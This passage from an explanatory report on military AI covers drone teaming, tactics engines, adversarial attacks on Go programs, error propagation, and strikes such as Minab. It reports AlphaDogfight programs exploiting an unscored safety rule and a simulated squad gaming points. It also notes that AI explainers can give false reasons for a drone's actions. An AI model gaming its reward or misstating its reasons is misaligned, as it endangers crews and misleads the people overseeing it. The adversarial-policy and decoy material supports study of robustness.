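After these flights, two aircraft of each type flew to Florida in early December for Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise, which would pair them with crewed fighters. In September, an officer of the unit that experiments with CCAs had said that the aircraft had not yet taken part in such an exercise "for real", according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, note that the Air Force still has challenges to address, and link to a general's warning that pilots risk being overwhelmed by data when they control the drones. As of that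 report, the public record shows that the aircraft can fly, follow orders and release a weapon, but not how well a mixed formation divides its tasks when plans change, links fail and several pilots want the same drone.

### Army formations and orders in ordinary language

The U.S. Army is trying what it calls human-machine integrated formations, in which robots and drones go ahead of ground troops. In an exercise at Fort Irwin in early 2024, troops sent machines first into a mock village. Public accounts mostly describe what the machines did. To find out whether these formations protect soldiers, the Army would need to run the same attack with and without the machines, and count the soldiers it had to pull from other tasks to operate, guard and recover the machines.

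In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize competition for an "orchestrator", software that would let a commander direct groups of drones in ordinary language. The aim is to free people from menus and individual controls, which would let one person supervise more vehicles. The announcement did not report a tested capability.

Giving orders in ordinary language would make it harder to find the hidden weight that the software gives to crew safety relative to speed. A commander who says "scout the crossing quickly, but keep the crew safe" has not said whether safety is a limit or a preference, or how many minutes of delay are acceptable for it. The software still has to turn the sentence into a number, and a different wording might produce a different number. To guard against this, the software could read its interpretation back to the commander before anything moves, for example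 that the drone will scout, the crew's risk will stay below 1%, and the job will take seven more minutes of flying than the fastest option.

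## Tactics engines: software that changes the plan during a mission

An assignment that was good at take-off can become a bad one later in the mission. A tactics engine is software that selects or changes units' moves during a mission. Companies sell this kind of software under other names, such as Scientific Systems' "Collaborative Mission Autonomy". It takes operators' inputs before a mission and replans for a team of uncrewed aircraft in flight, according to Defense Advancement's *SSCI Conducts Autonomous Multi-Vehicle Defensive Counter Air Missions*.

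In the river evacuation, planning software might order the drone to hold the relay above a certain hill from nine o'clock. The software's job ends once it sends that order. An autopilot then keeps the drone above the hill in a crosswind. Only a tactics engine would send the drone to a different hill if contact between the banks failed.

As with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, developers can build and test the software that flies the aircraft separately from the software that chooses what it does. In August 2025 Shield AI flew two of the U.S. Navy's BQM-177A target drones off California. According to Naval Aviation News (2025), one drone demonstrated a software layer that turns mission commands into flight-control movements, and the other added autonomous behaviours.

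### Three designs

The simplest tactics engine chooses among fixed plays, which are responses that people wrote in advance. A behaviour tree arranges the plays by priority, and the software runs through it from the top several times a second. A very small one for the relay drone might read:

1. If the battery is below 25%, return to base.
2. If the banks have had no contact for 30 seconds, fly to the backup relay point.
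3. Otherwise, hold position.

The order of the rules matters because, with the first two swapped, a drone low on battery would fly to the backup point and might not get home. A tree with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations, few enough for testers to check every one. The tree's weakness is any situation that nobody foresaw. If thick smoke covers the backup point, for example, this drone will fly into it.

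A learned policy replaces the written rules with a neural network trained by trial and error. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes one that flew a simulated F-16. An upper policy picks one of three lower policies to suit the current state of the fight, and the chosen policy moves the controls 50 times a second. The team trained each lower policy separately with its own reward. A reviewer can learn a little from a log of which lower policy was active at any moment. But each lower policy has a layer of 12,288 artificial neurons, so every quantity it observes adds 12,288 numerical weights, and nobody can work out its tactics by reading them.

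In the third design, a language model acts as an agent: it takes an instruction in ordinary language and calls other programs, such as a map or a route planner, to carry it out. MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked such agents for a drone route from an airfield in Texas to the Rio Grande, along the river for seven miles and back. The agents found the most direct route that avoided no-fly zones and respected altitude limits. This was pre-flight planning, and to work as a tactics engine, the agents would have to call their tools again whenever conditions changed. A model that needs several seconds to answer is too slow to steer a fighter, but it could choose the next task for a slow drone.

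| Design | Predictability | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plays | High in situations that the writers foresaw | People can read every rule, and a log shows which one applied |
| Learned policy | Good near its training conditions; a small change in input can produce an unexpected move | People can watch what it does but cannot read its weights as reasons |
| Language-model agent | Lowest, because rewording an instruction can change the result | A log shows each tool call, but the model's stated reasons may not be the real ones |

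Developers can combine the designs, for example by letting a learned policy fly inside limits that fixed rules enforce. Pope and colleagues noted that the autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems then in service were all rule-based, and attributed this to a lack of trust in AI.

### Air Combat Evolution and the missing safety rules

DARPA set up its Air Combat Evolution programme to build that trust. It began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16s. On 20 August 2020 the winner, Heron Systems' Falco, beat an experienced F-16 instructor with the call sign "Banger" by five fights to none.

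The simulation had no gun. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its own nose. Pope and colleagues, whose program came second, give the damage per second as

(3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500,

where d is the distance in feet, between 500 and 3,000. Outside that range the damage is zero. At 1,750 feet the rate is 0.5, and it peaks at 1 when the aircraft are exactly 500 feet apart. The simulation's built-in reward counted the damage an aircraft dealt and subtracted nothing for a near-collision, though teams could add reward terms of their own.

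The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes how Falco turned straight at its opponents, fired, and veered away at the last moment. Falco won 213 fights against other programs and lost 16. But Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit head-on gunshots. In Aviation Week's article *DARPA*, the programme's manager said that both aircraft in the final routinely broke these limits. Banger said that his training had made him reluctant to fly that way, and that the AI exploited this. The AI also had perfect information about both aircraft.

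The organisers had left a rule out of the score, and the programs exploited the omission. The simulated squad in Corbett's experiment similarly collected points for approaching an enemy it never fought. Whether breaking the rule is a fault depends on the mission. It would be unacceptable in a training flight with people aboard, but the training limits do not apply in real combat. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such a shot for him.

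DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that it made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. This time the team trained and tested the AI agents on collision avoidance and combat training rules. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put the aircraft little more than a second apart if that was the closing speed.

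Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots aboard never had to take over during the dogfights. According to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, DARPA said in a video that the aircraft never broke human norms for safe flight. This is good evidence that developers can repair a known gap in a score. It reveals little about how well the agents fought, because officials withheld the number of wins and losses. They said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. Aircraft flown by machine learning also had no route to flight certification.

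Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, drew a stronger conclusion from DARPA's work. He argued that people can supervise AI in combat but will lose if they try to intervene, because the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and AI needs a microsecond. Falco's record only partly supports him. It sent commands about ten times a second, not much faster than a quick pilot, and its developers attributed its success to smooth, precise aiming. But Kendall's practical point still holds, because nobody can review a choice of manoeuvre in the second before two jets pass each other.

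### Conditions outside the training

The AlphaDogfight simulator gave each program its opponent's exact position, whereas real sensors give noisy and incomplete data. In April 2026 the Air Force Test Pilot School tested an AI agent on live data, using an infrared sensor on the X-62A to track a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin, which developed the agent, reports in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) that it flew 27 intercepts in eight flights. This is a real advance over tests with simulated targets, but the company does not give the number of failed attempts or compare the results with its simulations, so readers cannot tell how much the agent's performance drops on real data.

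In a parallel series of flights, the school tested rules meant to keep an agent within limits its users set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI had also flown an ordinary F-16, one of a group fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot in these jets can switch between human and AI control. The next programme will use them to test several agents at once in combat beyond visual range. The general who was running that programme said many hard questions remained about how far such agents could be trusted in the confusion of war.

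Unfamiliar teammates can cause as much trouble as unfamiliar sensors. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested a policy that had learned a cooperative cooking game by playing with copies of itself. It scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The method used to train that partner is designed to exclude partners that merely sabotage the game. A relay drone that has trained only with copies of itself may similarly fail when working with a helicopter crew that does sensible things in an unfamiliar order.

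Enemies also change their tactics. In drone warfare they do so monthly, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack*. At that rate, a policy that takes two months to train and approve would always be prepared for outdated tactics.

### Opponents who look for a blind spot

The best-documented attacks on a strong tactical program come from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games early by passing too soon. A simple rule against such passes stopped this attack completely, and they then trained a second attacker against the protected version.

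The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against an unprotected KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker was not a good Go player, and amateurs could beat it.

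For most of each lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. A member of the research team learned the strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 test games. After further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games.

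In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was a later KataGo with much more of this practice. A new attacker won 91% of games against it with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. The second defence put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh attacker then beat it in 81% of games, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. The third replaced the neural network with one of a different design, and that program lost 78% of its games to another ring attack.

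The defences still helped, and protecting a program against any one known attack took few resources. When the version from the nine rounds examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, the fresh attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4%, although a different attacker still won 42% of games when the program searched far deeper. Training against varied opponents may also help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several finished policies by training a new opponent against each, and reports that almost all the policies trained in two-player games were harder to exploit than one trained alone. Falco learned against a league of 102 other programs. Earlier versions of Falco often flew too low when defending, and Banger tried to exploit this, but the developers had already fixed it.

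The difference between average and worst-case performance matters more in war than in most uses of software. A policy that beats 97 of 100 styles of play would win 97% of the time against an opponent who picks a style at random, but it would lose every time to an opponent who finds and uses one of the other three.

Attacking a Go program is easier in one way, because the researchers could play as many practice games as they liked against a copy of their target. A military opponent would need to capture or steal the software, or learn from watching it. Without adjustment, the attack also won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other Go programs. In other ways, software used on a battlefield is harder to defend, because Go has fixed rules, a limited set of legal moves and no sensors to deceive.

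### What the person approved

Because a person may have no time to object during a mission, a tactics engine's authority rests on what somebody approved beforehand.

Suppose the relay drone loses the link to its operator and moves to a second hill. If the order named only the first hill, nobody approved the move. If the order was to relay communications between the river's banks while staying within two kilometres of the river, the commander approved a purpose and an area, and the software chose a point within that area. In both cases the software acted rather than advised, because nobody could reject its choice. If the second hill might lie across a border, the limits of the approved area deserve more of the commander's attention than the choice of hill.

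A tool that updates an approved plan is harder to classify. Suppose the commander approves a plan at noon in which the drone scouts the crossing, and at one o'clock the tool receives new data and reassigns the scouting to the helicopter. The commander has approved only the noon version. The tool is giving advice if it displays the change and waits, but it is acting without approval if it sends the new tasks straight to the crew. A headquarters could reasonably allow small changes without new approval, but it should measure them against the version the commander saw, because twelve updates that each delay take-off by a seemingly unimportant five minutes add up to an hour.

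An approved play can also let software pick the moment. The commander might order the first evacuees to start across as soon as the drone's camera shows that the crossing is clear. Here a person approved the action and the condition for it, while the software judges whether the condition has been met. Suppose it checks a blocked crossing once a minute and wrongly reports it clear 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false start within an hour is

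1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%.

Requiring two clear results in a row would cut this to about 0.6%. The actual improvement would be smaller, because fog that causes an error in one check will probably cause the same error in the next. A commander asked to approve such a play needs the error rate for the whole period, not for a single check. On an armed drone, the same permission could make the play subject to policy on autonomous weapons.

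### Delegating to an officer and to software

Armies already allow subordinates to change a plan without asking. Under what the U.S. Army calls mission command, the commander states the intent and junior leaders decide how to achieve it as conditions change. The doctrine requires competent people working in "an environment of mutual trust and shared understanding", as quoted in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025).

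Software can meet the condition of competence, at least for a narrow task. Testers can run a tactics engine through the same mission thousands of times, which would be impossible with a captain. Fatigue also doesn't affect the software, so it applies a boundary the same way in the tenth hour as in the first.

Shared understanding is much harder to build into software. An officer told to keep two riverbanks in contact also knows many things the order leaves out, such as that a drone shouldn't land on the road the evacuees are using. Software has only its inputs, its training and its rules. Anduril's Lattice for Mission Autonomy "understands mission intent", according to Defense Advancement's *Anduril Launches Software to Manage Teams of Autonomous Systems*. A buyer could test that claim by running missions in which the order's wording conflicts with its purpose and counting how often the software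 serves the purpose.

Delegation also relies on the subordinate noticing when a situation is beyond them and asking for help. Developers can program software to call a person when its confidence is low, but this would not have helped KataGo, whose confidence stayed high until it was too late. Officers can be overconfident too, but they differ from one another, so an opponent who deceives one cannot count on deceiving the next. With software, a trick that works on one copy of a program is likely to work on every copy.

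People come to trust each other as they build a shared record, and officers are accountable for their decisions. A tactics engine can build a record too, but a major software update makes part of it out of date. The engine cannot be held accountable, so responsibility stays with the people who approved and fielded it. Matei and Reed, who favour AI in command, cite a warning from the scholars Sparrow and Henschke that if people trust a reliable machine too much, it may end up commanding the human team in practice.

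### Reviewing the mission afterwards

Pilots build much of their trust in each other in the debrief, where they review a mission and ask why each person acted as they did. A drone cannot take part, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory is developing a tool called ARCADE for the Air Force unit that experiments with Collaborative Combat Aircraft. ARCADE analyses flight data and pre-mission information, and pilots question it as if it were the drone's pilot. The unit has a prototype to test.

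ARCADE's main benefit is saving time. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, said pilots could find the answers in the raw data, but a debrief may involve dozens of questions. The team's leader, Andrew Heier, acknowledged that ARCADE is prone to the same hallucinations and bias as public language models. He said the team had made progress on both, but the laboratory's account includes no accuracy figures.

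Using AI to explain the decisions of an AI-controlled drone might lead pilots to trust the drone more because of a false explanation. Pilots can use the flight log to check an answer about what happened, such as when the drone turned, but an answer about why it turned is harder to check. Although a behaviour tree can record the rule that caused the turn, a learned policy leaves no such record, and a language model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the turn.

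Engineers can test ARCADE's explanations by replaying the recorded data. If ARCADE attributes a turn to a radar signal in the north, they can delete that signal from the recording and run the drone's software again. If the drone still turns at the same moment, the explanation is probably wrong. They could also plant known faults in practice missions and count how many ARCADE finds. Neither test would catch an error in the recording itself, because the drone's software and ARCADE would be using the same bad data.

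## How errors travel from data to operations

A plan can fail because one of the facts behind it was wrong, even if all the software works as designed. Engineers describe how this happens with the terms fault, error and failure. As Algirdas Avižienis and three other computer scientists defined them in 2004, a fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the incorrect state that the fault produces inside a system, and a failure occurs when the system gives the wrong service to someone who relies on it. An error can remain in a database for years without causing a failure. Error propagation occurs when an error passes through later steps until it affects what units do.

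### A wrong record at the river

Suppose the evacuees at the river can also leave by bus over a road bridge downstream. A flood cracked the bridge two days ago. An engineer reported the damage by radio, but the clerk who took the message never updated the database, which still lists the bridge as open. The missed update is the fault, the incorrect "open" entry is the error, and the failure occurs when buses full of people reach a bridge they can't cross.

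| Step | What happens | What could catch the mistake | What makes it look more certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | The software draws the bridge as a usable route | A recent aerial photograph, or the date of the last inspection | The symbol has no date and looks the same as one for a bridge that somebody inspected today |
| Option | The planning tool ranks a bus convoy over the bridge first | An officer who asks which facts the ranking depends on | The option has a score and a travel time to the minute |
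| Task list | The allocation software gives the buses time slots and uses the drone as a relay | A rule that somebody must scout every route before people use it | Several other tasks now depend on the bridge |
| Order | The commander approves the plan and the staff sends it out | A subordinate who knows the area and questions the route | The order carries the commander's authority |
| Movement | The buses set off | A drone flying ahead, or the first driver to see the crack | Drivers further back see the convoy moving and assume the route is clear |

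At every step, the only evidence that the bridge is open is one old database entry. In this example, the error also removes a check. The drone could have scouted the bridge, but the allocation software's rules require scouting only where a route's condition is unknown.

An error does more harm the later it is found. Someone who doubts the map before the buses leave can check it with a radio call. If the bridge is 40 minutes away and the crack is found only when the buses get there, they will have lost 80 minutes of daylight by the time they return.

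In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a method that engineers can use while designing a system to find how errors could travel through it. The engineers draw a diagram of what the people and the software do, mark each point where one passes something to the other, and list the ways that exchange could go wrong. They then trace each problem back to its causes and forward to its effects.

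The paper's invented example is an AI tool that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller, who can't make sense of a recommendation in time. An engineer using the method would first trace the problem back to its possible causes. The data could be at the edge of what the tool was designed for, or the tool could change its answer whenever its inputs change slightly. The engineer would then trace the problem forward to its possible effects, which include the controller ignoring the tool or following it without understanding it. The effects also depend on the design of the next step. A program that waits for a change to persist before acting on it will steady an erratic recommendation, while a second unstable program may make it worse. The paper illustrates the method but does not test whether engineers who use it find more problems.

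### What three checks are worth

Suppose 2% of bridge records are wrong, and three officers check each record. Each officer catches 80% of the mistakes and misses 20%. If the checks are independent, the share of records that are wrong and get past all three is

0.02 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00016, or 0.016%.

Out of 10,000 records, 200 are wrong and fewer than two of those get through.

Now suppose all three officers consult the same engineering database, which includes the damage in 80% of cases. When the damage is missing, all three see the word "open" and agree with each other. They act as one check, and the share that gets through is

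0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

That is 40 records out of 10,000, 25 times as many. Even more get through if the map software drew the bridge from that same database, because comparing the map with the database then catches nothing and the full 2% remains.

Plans depend on many records, so these small percentages add up. For a plan that relies on 50 records with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.8% with three independent checks, 18% with one shared database and 64% with no effective check.

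Even occasional sharing does damage. Suppose the officers normally use separate sources, but one time in ten the network is down and they all fall back on the same database. The share that gets through is then

0.02 × (0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.000544, or about 0.054%,

more than three times the figure for fully independent checks.

A fourth officer checking the shared database would not help, but a drone flying over the bridge could, because its camera doesn't depend on what the clerk typed. If the drone spotted 80% of the remaining mistakes, the error rate would fall from 0.4% to 0.08%.

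### Common-cause errors

A common-cause error is a mistake that defeats several checks at once because they all depend on the same source. The source may be a database, a simulator, a language model or an assumption that everyone learned on the same course.

Separate teams can make the same mistake without sharing any data. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. The researchers then ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but the versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

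Language models have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A headquarters might buy one tool to write plans, another to check them and a third to play the enemy, and find that all three run on the same model. Using three different models would help, but less than it would if their errors were independent.

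Shared data can also make one report look like several. Larwood and colleagues point out that some statistical systems give an input more weight each time they receive it. Suppose a staff thinks the bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and a driver whose reports are right 80% of the time says it is open. The probability that it is open rises to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. But the driver's report might reach the software three times, as a text message, a situation report and a map update. If the software treats these as three independent reports, it multiplies the odds together and gets 64 to 1, or 98.5%, even though nobody has looked at the bridge again.

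### Belgrade, Kunduz and the Patriot losses

On 7 May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a congressional committee that July that the agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement office. An officer who had only the office's street address estimated its position from the numbering on nearby streets, a method unsuitable for aiming bombs. The embassy had moved in 1996, but none of the databases that reviewers used to validate targets showed its new location. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right one, but his warning did not stop the strike. China has never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. On Tenet's account, the bombs hit the building they were aimed at, and the choice of target was a common-cause error made without AI.

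Correct records did not prevent an American AC-130 gunship from firing on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015, killing 42 people. According to the investigation U.S. Central Command published in April 2016, the aircraft had taken off early to support troops, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites. Its communications equipment then failed, so headquarters could not send the list. When the crew entered the coordinates of their intended target, a building held by the Taliban, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description and settled on the hospital.

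About a minute before firing, the crew gave headquarters the coordinates of the building they were going to attack. Headquarters had the hospital on its list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched. The investigators blamed human error compounded by failures of process and equipment, but Médecins Sans Frontières called for an independent inquiry.

The Patriot losses of 2003 were more clearly caused by a machine. In March a Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British inquiry found that the battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad. The Tornado's friendly identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked its full communications links to other units. Like the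 crew of the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the battery's crew had very little time to decide. In early April another Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised how heavily Patriot relied on automatic operation. It also noted that real threats had been rare, with nine engagements of ballistic missiles compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Software that mistook an aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 flights would have done so about four times. An error rate that looks excellent in testing can therefore be too high when almost everything the system detects is friendly.

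### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Other outlets credit the same account to Bloomberg, so their stories do not independently confirm it.

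In this account, the error began with an old record of the school's site, which had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 the school had its own entrances and was walled off from the compound, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database that informs targeting. That database continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

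Staff entered the site into Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes in Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

The officials also said that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams had reviewed the Minab site. The Pentagon had cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. These reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

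The officials mainly criticized how people used AI. They said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that nothing shows its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, the staff skipped a check because they wrongly thought Maven did it.

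The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Nor has anyone published evidence that a model misidentified the building. Staff working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake, and the CIA made a similar one in Belgrade. However, a slower process would have left more time for someone to compare the record with a recent image, though the public evidence can't show whether anyone would have done so.

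Outside investigators have looked mostly at what the missiles hit and whether the attack was lawful. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring military compound, and said outdated intelligence might explain the strike. A fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The U.S. State Department said it gave the report no credibility.

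The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. In October, sources told reporters that Pentagon officials planned to withhold their own report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing, although officials had for months described it as nearly complete. Until the Pentagon publishes the report, the explanation of how the error travelled depends on accounts from a few unnamed people.

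The table separates the causes in the four cases. The entries for Minab come from press accounts, not a published investigation.

| Case | Data | People and organisation | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Databases lacked the embassy's new location | An officer used an unsuitable method; a warning did not stop the strike | No reported malfunction |
| Kunduz, 2015 | The list of protected sites was correct but not on the aircraft | The crew chose the wrong building; headquarters did not connect the coordinates with the list | Communications failed; sensors pointed at a field |
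| Patriot, 2003 | The battery that hit the Tornado lacked information from other units | Crews had little time to question the classification | Software classified friendly aircraft as missiles |
| Minab, 2026 | The main database still listed the school as a military site | Staff worked in haste, relied on Maven to flag problems and did not consult civilian harm specialists | No published evidence of a malfunction |

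### Claimed benefits in the same war

The best-known claim that AI protected people in the war comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command. He told a Senate committee in May 2026 that a small team had used AI tools since the first day to warn drones and crewed aircraft about Iranian threats. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports that the tools converted top secret intelligence to a lower classification and delivered it to cockpits in two to three seconds, when people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes.

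The claim is plausible because old information causes errors. An air defence launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 to 15 kilometres from its reported position after 20 to 30 minutes, but only 25 metres away after three seconds. Here automation makes the picture more accurate as well as quicker to produce.

Conley said his command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft. By then Iran had shot down two American aircraft. The public account does not include the data or explain how anyone counted the aircraft saved. A comparison between similar flights with and without the warnings would be more convincing. Conley said the tool puts people "on the loop", so a mistake in converting or labelling a report could reach a cockpit before anyone noticed it.

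Warnings can also fail without any known contribution from AI. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that an Army review found radar had not detected the drone. About 20 minutes before the strike, a loudspeaker had announced an "all clear", and soldiers had taken off their helmets. A fair assessment of AI in the war would count failures like this one as well as those in operations that used AI.

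### Speed and polished output

A headquarters that makes decisions faster will make more mistakes unless its error rate falls to match. If it makes ten times as many decisions, its error rate must fall to one-tenth of what it was to keep the number of mistakes the same.

Faster planning also removes unintended checks. Suppose the staff finishes its plan at ten, a patrol reports the cracked bridge at eleven, and the buses leave at noon. The staff has an hour to change the route. If software finishes the plan at nine and the buses leave at half past ten, the report arrives too late. The staff could instead keep the noon departure and use the extra time to scout the bridge.

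Polished output can hide uncertainty. A driver's report that the bridge "looked all right on Tuesday" becomes a green line on a map. If a plan depends on five independent facts, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%, but the commander can't see this if the plan states each one as certain. Larwood and colleagues list how uncertainty is handled among the things engineers should examine. A system that ignores how reliable each input is will perform poorly when a doubtful report contradicts a solid one.

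Operators cannot rely on confidence scores alone to catch errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that AI classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence, and that operators generally have no tools yet to tell them when an output is more likely to be wrong. An image classifier trained on European or winter scenes may perform badly in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may fail if the only pictures available in combat are blurred.

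The brief also lists several operational risks that weaken human checking. Staff may lose some of their critical thinking if they hand too much of it to software, though the studies the brief cites show only a correlation with AI use. They may accept the computer's answer too readily, which is called automation bias, or stop cross-checking because they believe the software already "cross-checks everything". Leaders may leave too little time for human judgement, and may also cut the staff who provide it.

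The brief came out in July 2026. Two months later, the officials' account of Minab included excessive reliance on software, hurried work and missing reviewers. Their account makes the risks credible, but one case based on anonymous sources does not show how common such problems are.

Missing data can be as harmful as wrong data. In an example from the brief, scheduling software finds two suitable jets and two available pilots for a mission, but has no record of whether the pilots are qualified to use the weapon. If the software treats a blank as "qualified", it may schedule a mission that the pilots can't fly. If it treats a blank as "not qualified", it may leave a capable crew on the ground. Showing the blank to a person avoids both mistakes but takes time.

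### Handoffs between AI agents

Some planning systems pass work between several language-model agents, and each handoff can lose a detail or add a mistake. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, sorts the problems found in records of multi-agent systems into 14 types. The systems were mostly working on tasks like programming and mathematics. In three types especially relevant to planning, an agent fails to ask for clarification, withholds information that another agent needs, or ignores what another agent has told it.

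In *The Digital Battle Staff*, Marshall (2026), a retired U.S. Army officer, compares groups of agents to a military staff. He reports that the final collection covered more than 1,600 records from seven systems, which failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time. He writes that 68% of the failures happened before the work began or after it ended. That figure is too high, because it combines system design problems with checking problems, and the design category includes faults that happen during the work, such as repeating a step or losing earlier parts of a conversation.

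In the river example, a mapping agent might write "bridge open, last inspected in March, unconfirmed since the flood". A summarising agent could shorten this to "bridge open" and pass only that to the scheduling agent. A checking agent that compares the schedule with the summary will find that they match. To catch the problem, it would need the original record or, better, a new observation of the bridge.

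The way agents work together greatly affects their errors and performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), from researchers at Google and MIT, compared five arrangements in 180 experiments. Relative to a single agent, errors grew 17.2-fold when several agents worked independently without checking each other, and 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinated them. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On a financial task that the agents could split into separate parts, central coordination improved performance by about 81%.

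In military planning, several agents could usefully collect weather, fuel and road reports at the same time. Turning those reports into a plan is more sequential, because the route affects the timetable and the timetable affects how much fuel is needed. None of the systems in these two studies planned a military operation, so their failure rates don't predict how often a headquarters tool would fail.

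### Deception and corrupted data

The arithmetic of independent checks assumes that errors are accidental. An opponent can choose errors that the checks are likely to miss, so an officer who catches 80% of accidental mistakes may catch far fewer deliberate ones.

Armies have long used decoys. A dummy vehicle may fool both a person looking at a photograph and software trained on real vehicles. Combining sensors helps because the decoy must then resemble a real vehicle in both camera and heat-sensor images. But a well-made decoy can do this, and the agreement between sensors then makes the false target seem more certain. People can also deceive software in ways that would not fool a person, as researchers did when they beat the Go program KataGo.

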